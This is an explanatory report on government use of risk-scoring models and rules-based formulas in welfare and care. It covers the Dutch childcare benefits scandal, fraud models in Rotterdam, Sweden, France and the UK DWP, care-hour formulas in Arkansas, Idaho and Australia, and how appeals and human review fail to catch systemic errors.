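In an invented example, childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent should pay the other €2,000 but can prove paying only €1,700. If the authority recalculated the benefit in proportion to the €11,700 the parent can account for, the benefit would be €9,750 and the parent would repay €250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, and parents who had used the benefit for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros.

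Officials did further harm that neither the model nor the rule required. The anti-fraud team targeted whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, assuming that around 80 per cent of the people in such a group were cheating. In its best-known case, it stopped payments to about 300 families before establishing what any of them had done. The authority also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the 300 families and should compensate them. Her advice was accurate, as the internal legal warning in Australia had been, but her superiors did not act on it.

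Roughly, the biased model mainly affected who suffered, and the all-or-nothing rule affected how much they lost. If the authority had chosen families by lottery, the rule would still have bankrupted those who had lost a receipt, but it would have affected Dutch and foreign parents at similar rates. If the rule had been proportionate, the model would still have sent investigators to the wrong families, but most would have owed little or nothing. The anti-fraud team affected both who suffered and how much they lost, and it didn't need a model to do so. An audit of the software alone would have found the nationality indicator but missed the reason a missing €300 became a €10,000 debt.

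#### Resignation and compensation

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, and Rutte won the election two months later.

Families had lost homes, jobs and marriages. According to Big Brother Watch, the scandal pushed thousands of people into poverty and led some to take their own lives. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had at some point placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents in care. It did not find that the affair had made placement more likely, compared with similar families, and many of these households were already in difficulty when the letters arrived.

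The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. About 69,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by early 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Thousands were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses, more than four years after the resignation. Palmen had by then become the junior minister in charge of redress. The compensation will cost billions of euros, many times what the authority reclaimed from the families.

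### What outsiders found in Rotterdam, Sweden and France

The Dutch regulator could enter the tax authority's offices and demand its files. Journalists and campaigners have had to rebuild other models from whatever an agency released, so how much they could establish depended on that material.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave risk scores to about 30,000 welfare recipients a year, using a model that the consultancy Accenture had first developed. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a collaboration between the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, reporters obtained the model, its 315 input variables and the 12,707 past investigations that the city had trained it on. This let them change one fact about a hypothetical person at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children, being young and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. Some inputs were caseworkers'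 impressions of a person, so a judgement that an official had typed into a comment box could count towards an investigation years later.

The reporters could use the model to work out who would get a high score, but they had no random sample of recipients, so they could not tell how many high scorers had broken a rule. Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021 after criticism from its own audit office. The city acknowledged that it could never make the model entirely free of bias or the appearance of bias. Amsterdam later spent years trying to design a fairer system but dropped it after a pilot.

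The Swedish Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since 2013 to choose which parents to check when they claimed for days off with a sick child. The agency refused to disclose how the system worked, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used outcome data on several thousand claims from 2017, which a government inspectorate had collected for an earlier study. The data covered both people selected by the system and people chosen at random. With the random group, the reporters could test for errors as well as unequal selection.

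A 2024 investigation found that a Swedish welfare agency's risk-scoring system disproportionately picked women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also more likely to flag people in these groups when they had done nothing wrong, and was worse at finding men and high earners who had claimed incorrectly. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that publishing details would help people evade the system. In 2018, it had rejected an inspectorate's warning that the selection did not treat people equally. It stopped using the system after the Swedish data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025.

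France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, gives risk scores to households that include almost half the population. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the source code of two versions of the scoring algorithm used between 2010 and 2018, but not of the one in use at the time of its analysis. In that analysis, published in 2023, the group calculated scores for typical families and found that having a low income, being out of work, living on minimum-income support and spending a large share of income on rent each raised the score, as did working while receiving a disability allowance.

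The fund answered that the model does not use nationality, that it looks for all overpayments rather than just fraud, and that a human inspector decides each case. This defence has some merit, because people whose income changes frequently have more to report and so make more mistakes, and a model that predicts mistakes will pick them out. But the inspections still fall on the poorest claimants, and much of the risk that the score measures comes from benefit rules that require them to report more often. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

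### Britain: the department marks its own model

DWP has published more about its model than the French or Swedish agencies have about theirs, though only under pressure. It released an internal analysis from February 2024 after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

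DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment covers the requests for advances that the model scored in the year to March 2025. It compares groups on how often the model referred their requests to an official as high risk, and how often officials refused the referred requests. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the request. A ratio of 1 means that two groups had the same rate, and DWP treats anything below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

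| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
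| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group, though striking, rests on 0.1 per cent of the requests, since people of that age rarely qualify for Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more serious, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them little more than half as often. DWP admits that the model is not working as well as it would expect for these older groups.

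Refusal rates were nearly equal for foreign and British applicants, as in the invented example above, so an honest foreign applicant was more than twice as likely as an honest British one to have their request held up for a check. DWP cannot infer from this that foreign applicants commit more fraud, and it does not say that they do.

DWP describes the results for couples and for people reporting an illness as good, because both ratios are below 1 and therefore "moving in the same direction". That is a weak test, because the model referred couples nearly as often as single people but officials refused them only a quarter as often. If officials refused 20 per cent of the single people referred to them, they would have refused fewer than 5 per cent of the couples. By that measure the model was worse for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose results DWP accepts are a problem.

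Age is the only characteristic protected by equality law for which DWP could test the model for discrimination. Its questions to claimants about ethnicity and other matters are optional, and fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model referred had answered them. In evidence to MPs quoted by Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International said that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating this as an excuse.

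#### What a referral costs, and what the model saves

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. Its best argument is that a referral has limited consequences. The official who decides does not know the score or even that a model sent the case. Officials also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, which keeps the labels from only repeating old suspicions. When an official approves a referred request, the typical claimant gets the money one day late, a much smaller harm than wrongly flagged Dutch parents suffered.

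The one-day figure is a median and covers only people whose requests officials approved. If an official wrongly refuses an honest applicant, that person goes without money for weeks, and the refusal counts as a success for the model in the statistics. The refusal may then become a label in the next round of training.

DWP says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection, but the assessment leaves out the percentages behind that ratio. If 2 per cent of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better would be right about 6 per cent of the time and wrong about 94 per cent. If the random rate were 10 per cent, it would be right 29 per cent of the time and wrong 71 per cent.

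The savings are also modest. Civil Service World puts the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, so these refusals are roughly one in 400. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud on advances. But the department's estimates, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises committee papers, went from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25. Those ranges overlap, and DWP has no programme of random enquiries that would measure the fraud exactly. The model may also deter people from attempting fraud, which the count of refusals would not show.

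One outside body has seen classified material about the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, saw it on a visit to DWP. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor, and that EU citizens protected by the withdrawal agreements face no increased risk of disadvantage. The public could not have learned the first finding any other way, but it does not explain the ratio of 2.27. If the IMA is right, DWP measured that ratio in a model that does not use nationality. Other facts about a claim, such as a short history of work in Britain, could produce the same result. The 2.27 covers all foreign nationals, so the figure for EU citizens could be lower, but neither body has published one.

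#### A new model for case reviews

DWP has wanted for some time to use models beyond advances. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that it had piloted them for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, savings and housing costs. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* counted four models in development or testing.

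The next use is Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are paid correctly. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* explains that the department has until now found cases through automation and data matching. According to the National Audit Office, reviewers found something wrong in 20 per cent of the claims they examined in 2024-25, when DWP had expected 24 per cent. So four in five people reviewed had a correct claim. The programme saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than a hundred times the direct saving from the advances model, which explains why DWP wants to choose cases better.

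In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied in a written answer on 22 October that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. That wording does not rule out a model that selects claims for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation and a member of staff handles the step between them.

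Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that the department was testing such a model. DWP said that the AI would only help to select cases and that staff would make every decision, the same assurance it gives about advances. The test is limited. Based on DWP's existing figures, the model would improve on the current method only if it found errors in clearly more than a fifth of the claims it picked. Researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants, which the department could check by reviewing a random sample of claims alongside those the model picks.

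A wrong referral also does more harm here than a day's delay. A review of an existing claim can last months, during which the claimant has to produce documents and account for their circumstances. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP began reviewing in August 2024. She attempted suicide during that review, and her doctor told DWP she was at risk. The review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, and a complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. DWP opened another review less than three months afterwards, though it is supposed to wait six, and a further one on 12 November 2026. There is no evidence that a model chose her. DWP apologised for the distress and told her she would face no more reviews.

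## What goes wrong when a formula sets a person's care?

Governments also use software to decide how much help an elderly or disabled person gets at home. In the past, a nurse or social worker visited, judged what the person needed and set a number of hours. In many programmes the visitor now fills in a questionnaire, and a formula sets the hours or the budget. Nobody suspects these people of fraud, and the formula applies to everyone in the programme, not only to those with conflicting records or high risk scores.

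Most of these formulas are rules-based, but they are harder to check than Robodebt's averaging. Australian law specified how to count a fortnight's income, and a person could use a payslip to prove a debt wrong. No statute specifies how many hours of care a woman with cerebral palsy who lives alone should get, so if a formula gives her too few, she has little to compare the result with.

### How answers become hours

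The assessor asks about everyday tasks, health and memory, and records each answer as a code. The formula puts the person in a class by turning the codes into points or testing them against a series of conditions. Everyone in a class gets the same hours of care or money. Clinicians or researchers usually design the scoring, drawing on expert opinion or on studies of how long carers spend with different patients. The government decides what each class is worth, based partly on how much it wants to spend.

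An invented tool asks about five tasks and gives points for each answer:

| Task | No help needed | Some help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in and out of bed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Using the toilet | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Eating | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Washing and dressing | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Taking medicines | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total determines the class:

| Points | Class | Hours of care a week |
|---|---|---|
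| 0–5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6–11 | 2 | 14 |
| 12–17 | 3 | 24 |
| 18–24 | 4 | 40 |

A woman who needs some help with all five tasks scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, which puts her in class 3 with 24 hours a week. If she tells the assessor that she manages her meals, because her daughter comes in and cuts up her food, her total falls to 10 and she gets 14 hours. The two-point drop cuts her care by more than 40 per cent, though her needs are the same. Someone with 17 points could lose five and still get 24 hours.

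Suppose she also has severe epilepsy and needs someone nearby in case of a seizure. The tool has no question about seizures, so they add nothing to her score. If the designers had given them 6 points, she would have reached 18 and received 40 hours. An assessor who visits her at home can see this need but has nowhere to record it. More careful interviewing would correct the answer about meals, but the tool would still leave out seizures, for her and for every other applicant who has them.

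### Arkansas: a formula that left out diabetes

Arkansas pays for home carers through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so that people who might otherwise need a nursing home can stay at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their hours of care, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula designed by academic researchers, the Resource Utilization Groups system. Nurses still asked more than 250 questions, but the software used about 60 items to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could not change the result.

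Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, was among the recipients who sued after similar cuts, with help from the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas. The state argued that nurses had been inconsistent and that a formula would treat people with the same needs alike. The argument had some merit, since two nurses can assess the same patient differently, and some recipients gained hours under the new system.

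The formula treated people with the same needs differently. During the litigation, it emerged that the software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes problems. A separate coding mistake produced wrong results for hundreds of people with cerebral palsy, mostly by lowering their hours of care. Some assessment questions also produced misleading answers in practice. An assessor could record an amputee as having no foot problems because he had no foot, and that answer could reduce his care.

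The courts decided the case on a different ground, the lack of proper public notice. Arkansas law requires agencies to tell the public about a proposed rule and invite comments. The department's notice about its changes to the programme did not explain that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. A judge temporarily barred the state from applying the formula to the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. The Supreme Court cited evidence that the plaintiffs had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and faced a greater risk of falls. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the department had adopted the formula unlawfully and banned its use. The department tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. In a separate case, a federal judge had found in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain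 the cuts.

On this reasoning, Arkansas would have lost even with a perfect formula, and could have won with the diabetes error still in the code if it had announced the change properly. The ruling stopped the cuts, but no court had to decide how many hours of care Dobbs or Ledgerwood needed.

### Idaho: a budget formula as a trade secret

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came closer to testing the formula itself. Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for support at home and in the community. Around 2011 many recipients saw their budgets fall, some by 20 or 30 per cent, with no change in their condition. When they asked why, the state's health department said it used a formula that was a trade secret.

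A group of recipients, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, sued in 2012, and a federal court made the state disclose its method, which was a spreadsheet. The state had started reasonably, by trying to predict how much support each person would need from past assessment and spending records. The plaintiffs' experts found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of the records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest. The remaining records were unlikely to represent all recipients fairly, because errors may be more common in records from particular offices or kinds of client. The experts also found statistical flaws in the formula itself.

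In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the budgets were arbitrary and violated the recipients' constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly, explain budget cuts properly in its letters, and improve its appeals process. He was also concerned that many recipients could not argue an appeal alone because of the disabilities that qualified them for support, so he required the state to make sure they had someone suitable to help. In a settlement approved in January 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method with recipients' involvement and to protect existing budgets in the meantime.

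Winmill's order to keep testing the formula required more of the state than the Arkansas ruling, which called for a one-time public notice. Testing has to be repeated because the people in a programme and the cost of their care change every year. But in both states, people had to lose care and find a lawyer before anyone outside the administration examined the formula.

### Australia makes the formula's answer final

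Australia has built a similar system on a national scale. Its Support at Home programme pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and other help for older people in their own homes. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) uses a rules-based algorithm to classify applicants into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The programme has eight ongoing levels, with annual budgets that ranged from about $10,700 to $78,100 when it began (amounts here are in Australian dollars). A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for funding.

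In December 2024 the government awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

The tool combines 11 previously validated questionnaires, and experts estimated how much support went with different answers, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The article warns that each questionnaire has its own error rate and that these errors compound. How much they compound depends on the kind of error. If the algorithm simply added up 11 scores with random errors of equal size, some of the errors would cancel out, and the typical error in the total would be about 3.3 times that of one score (the square root of 11) rather than 11 times. Errors in the same direction would add up in full, and older people who play down their difficulties to a stranger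 would produce such errors. The article also notes that no study has examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use, and that the algorithm may award systematically less than experts would.

Assessors were already using the questionnaire in 2024-25, but they lost the power to override the algorithm's result on 1 November 2025, when Support at Home started under a new Aged Care Act. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided this before the 2024-25 budget, about a year and a half earlier. At the same hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it took no account of their written observations.

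Many of the people affected did not know the change was coming. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told to expect some room for clinical judgement, and that the government did not consult the public before removing it. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email, marked as highly important, in which officials were agreeing "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch.

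### The evidence of wrong results

In the first five months the department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt. That is about 14 times the previous monthly rate. Publicity and the newness of the system probably account for part of the rise. If assessors kept up the previous year's pace of more than 200,000 assessments, the requests came from little more than 1 per cent of the people they assessed.

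Aged Care Guide, an information service for families, gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

When reviewers ruled on the substance, they changed the decision in 59 per cent of cases (132 of 224). This rate can't be applied to all the tool's results, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review and to see it through. The small number of requests is also not evidence that the other results are right, since frail people may not know that they can object, and two in five of those who did object gave up.

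Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when clients get larger budgets, so they have a reason to look for errors that leave budgets too low. But patient groups without that interest describe the same problem. MND Australia (2026), a charity for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body, reports that the algorithm gives its members inappropriate funding and priority. People with the disease can decline within months, so even an accurate assessment may soon be out of date, and a low priority category makes the wait for care longer.

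The invented tool has no question about epilepsy, and the real IAT has a similar gap. Palliative Care Australia, which campaigns for better end-of-life care, told Aged Care Insite that the IAT does not specifically assess palliative needs. An assessor who realises that someone is dying can put that in the notes but can't change the class.

### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026 and reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. It called the IAT a "technological black box", as EconoTimes reports. It objected mainly that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they believed to be clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not tell how the answers led to the result.

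It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was that people subject to automated decisions should have a way to seek review, an explanation in plain language and access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions, which is largely a matter for the government as a whole. (The Attorney-General is to lead a federal move to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.)

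The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment result. Reproducing a result would let a lawyer or a family's doctor enter the same answers and check for the kind of coding mistake that Arkansas made.

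The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia had warned in April that the investigation might miss the central issue if it looked only at complaints and not at the algorithm. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns secrecy and the lack of human discretion, and would stand even if nearly every classification were right. Measuring the error rate would mean having clinicians assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, then comparing the two. Two clinicians should assess each person, because the tool can hardly be expected to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

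### The department's defence

The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. But Webster, an opposition politician, writes in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that officials confirmed in a Senate hearing that the algorithm now in use had no live trial before its launch.

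Both accounts can be true. A trial of the questions shows whether assessors understand them and record the answers consistently, but not whether the formula puts people in the right class. The 2024-25 assessments were better evidence because the department could see how a proposed formula would have classified real applicants. But the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

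The department's other argument, and its strongest, is that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. If assessors could raise anyone's class, generous assessors would give their clients more than strict ones, and families who argue well might do better than people with nobody to speak for them. With a fixed budget, giving some people more would mean that others get less or wait longer.

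Still, a limited budget is a reason to make each class less generous, not to put people in the wrong class. Consistency only means that the same answers lead to the same result. If two people give the same answers but one of them is dying, the tool will treat them alike even though their needs are very different. The department could limit overrides by requiring written reasons and a second signature, and by publishing how often each assessor uses them. It would then learn which conditions the formula handles badly, information it loses when assessors have to accept every result.

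### The fight over human override

The Senate, where the Labor government has no majority, passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 over Labor's opposition. The bill, co-sponsored by the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock, would allow a qualified assessor to overturn the tool's result if it had underestimated the person's needs or priority. Assessors could not correct errors that favour applicants, so the bill's direct effect could only be to increase spending.

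Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported on 2 July that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised a new form of human oversight for contested decisions, to be worked out over the Australian winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. The bill still has to pass the House of Representatives, where the government is blocking it, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. Assessors still had no power to override the tool when the Ombudsman reported in late October.

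The Ombudsman recommended a broader power than the Senate's bill would give. It wants the law to let assessment delegates, who formally make the decision, replace the result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. An independent review will also examine how the algorithms set funding levels and priority, and the government is due to publish the findings and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

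The government will have to decide what counts as exceptional before the independent review has reported how often the tool is wrong. If errors turn out to be common in some group, such as people whose illnesses progress quickly, a route meant for rare cases will be too small for them.

In an interim report on 26 November 2026, a Senate committee recommended that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms, and that the government should review how much older people pay towards their own care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee also concluded that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and nursing homes too early, as Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports. This claim is stronger than any the Ombudsman made, and it is hard to quantify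 because neither body has measured the tool's accuracy. Yesil Science adds that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place. An override would also help only where an assessor notices the mistake and acts on it, and human reviewers often defer to software.

### The disability scheme is moving the same way

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, is adopting a similar approach. Planners have traditionally decided which supports were reasonable and necessary for each person and added up the cost. A 2024 law created a process in which an assessor measures the person's support needs and the agency calculates a total budget using a method set by the minister. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided planning tools that generate the budget after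 the assessment, and reports that many people fear "robo-planning". In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that staff would have no discretion to change the resulting budget, and that the appeals tribunal would no longer be able to set a new one and could only send the case back for another assessment.

Parliament passed a further law, the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026, on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. Two days after the vote, Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argued that letting an algorithm control care would damage people's lives. According to the scheme's own guide, *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), the first changes to take effect include a power for the minister to set maximum prices for supports and new limits on when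 participants can ask for a reassessment of their plan before the scheduled date. These first changes did not concern automated assessment.

The limits on reassessment could matter a great deal once a formula sets the budgets. Participants can ask for an early reassessment only if there has been a significant and ongoing change in their abilities and support needs, or in their home, education, work or informal support. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to do one. Someone whose needs and circumstances have not changed, but whose budget was wrong from the start because the tool left out a condition, does not qualify. That person can still ask for a plan variation, which covers short-term and urgent changes, or challenge the original decision through review and appeal.

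## Why do appeals and human reviewers miss systemic errors?

Someone who thinks a benefit decision is wrong can usually ask the agency to reconsider it and then appeal to a tribunal. In many programmes an official also checks the software's result before it takes effect. Both safeguards work best on a mistake about one person, such as a misread payslip. A faulty formula repeats the same mistake in every similar case, but reviewers see only the few cases that someone brings to them.

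### What due process promises

Due process is the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to welfare payments. New York City residents had sued because officials stopped their aid, or were about to, without any hearing. The city then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker and a supervisor had to agree that someone no longer qualified. The recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not speak to them. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

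The Court ruled that a hearing had to take place before payments stopped. People who qualify for welfare have nothing else to live on, so a wrong decision leaves them desperate while they wait, and having to search for food and rent makes it harder to fight the decision. The officials argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money and that most people accepted the decision without a challenge. The Court conceded that hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but held that recipients' need outweighed these costs.

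The agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients must be able to speak to the person who decides, see and dispute the evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have helped make the original decision, and must base the result on the evidence at the hearing. The judges considered written submissions unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. South Africa's online-only appeals would not have met these requirements.

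*Goldberg v. Kelly* applies only in the United States, and only to people whose payments are about to stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a hearing before disability insurance payments end, partly because eligibility for them does not depend on being poor. The right to a hearing is also individual. A hearing officer who finds that the agency got a family's income wrong restores that family's payment, but nothing in *Goldberg* requires anyone to check whether the same mistake affected other families.

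### How few wrong decisions reach a reviewer

Suppose faulty software makes 10,000 wrong decisions. If 5 per cent of the people affected appeal and 60 per cent of those 500 appeals succeed, reviewers correct 300 decisions and 9,700 stand. Even if the tribunal upheld all 500 appeals, 9,500 would stand. At a 60 per cent success rate, more than eight in ten of the people affected would have to appeal for reviewers to correct half the errors.

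The agency's statistics would look reassuring. If the 10,000 errors were among 200,000 decisions, reviewers would have overturned only 0.15 per cent of decisions, although 5 per cent were wrong.

Real figures can be much lower than in this example. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of automation in Australian social services, estimates that outside tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts, equivalent to five of the 10,000. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which tribunals questioned the income averaging behind the debts, about one for every 1,000 people with an averaged debt. Review requests were also rare in Australian aged care, at little more than 1 per cent of assessments.

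People cannot appeal against a mistake they do not recognise. *The Automated Welfare State* describes Centrelink's debt calculations as printouts full of acronyms, designed for data-entry staff. Internal reviewers had little time and often checked only basic facts, such as whether someone was part of a couple. Such checks can find a wrong entry in one person's record, but a robodebt could be false even when every entry was right.

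### Australia: rulings that nobody else saw

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal reviewed Centrelink decisions at two levels. First-level hearings were private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish the results. Either side could then ask for a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

Tribunal members questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114, so the department lost the argument roughly four times out of five. Kyrou, the tribunal's president when he gave this account, describes how the department carried on regardless. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, put specific questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions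 and did not say whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment and set the debt aside.

The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling. But the department did not tell the members who heard later cases about it, although Kyrou says its duties as a government litigant required it to. It justified continuing by arguing that not every member had rejected averaging. In May 2018 one recommendation against appealing included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Nobody told the department's Secretary about the adverse rulings, although the law required the Secretary to take tribunal decisions into account. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New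 Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, says the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these decisions.

Each successful appeal cancelled one applicant's debt, but the department kept using the method that had produced it.

The royal commission recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level rulings and that agencies alert senior officials to them. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and the tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy consequences. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a panel of senior members can issue guidance decisions that most other members must consider in similar cases. The law also revived the Administrative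 Review Council, a watchdog for the whole appeals system, which the government had defunded in the budget year Robodebt began.

Kyrou thinks the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers. He is probably right that the rulings would have become public. But he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. The department did avoid a court ruling by dropping Madeleine Masterton's debt. The new powers also do not let the tribunal order an agency to correct the debts of people who never applied to the tribunal.

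### The Netherlands: a court that upheld the mistake

Dutch parents who appealed had a different problem. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State (Raad van State), accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019. If the 10,000 wrong decisions had been based on that rule, almost no appeal would have succeeded, however many people appealed.

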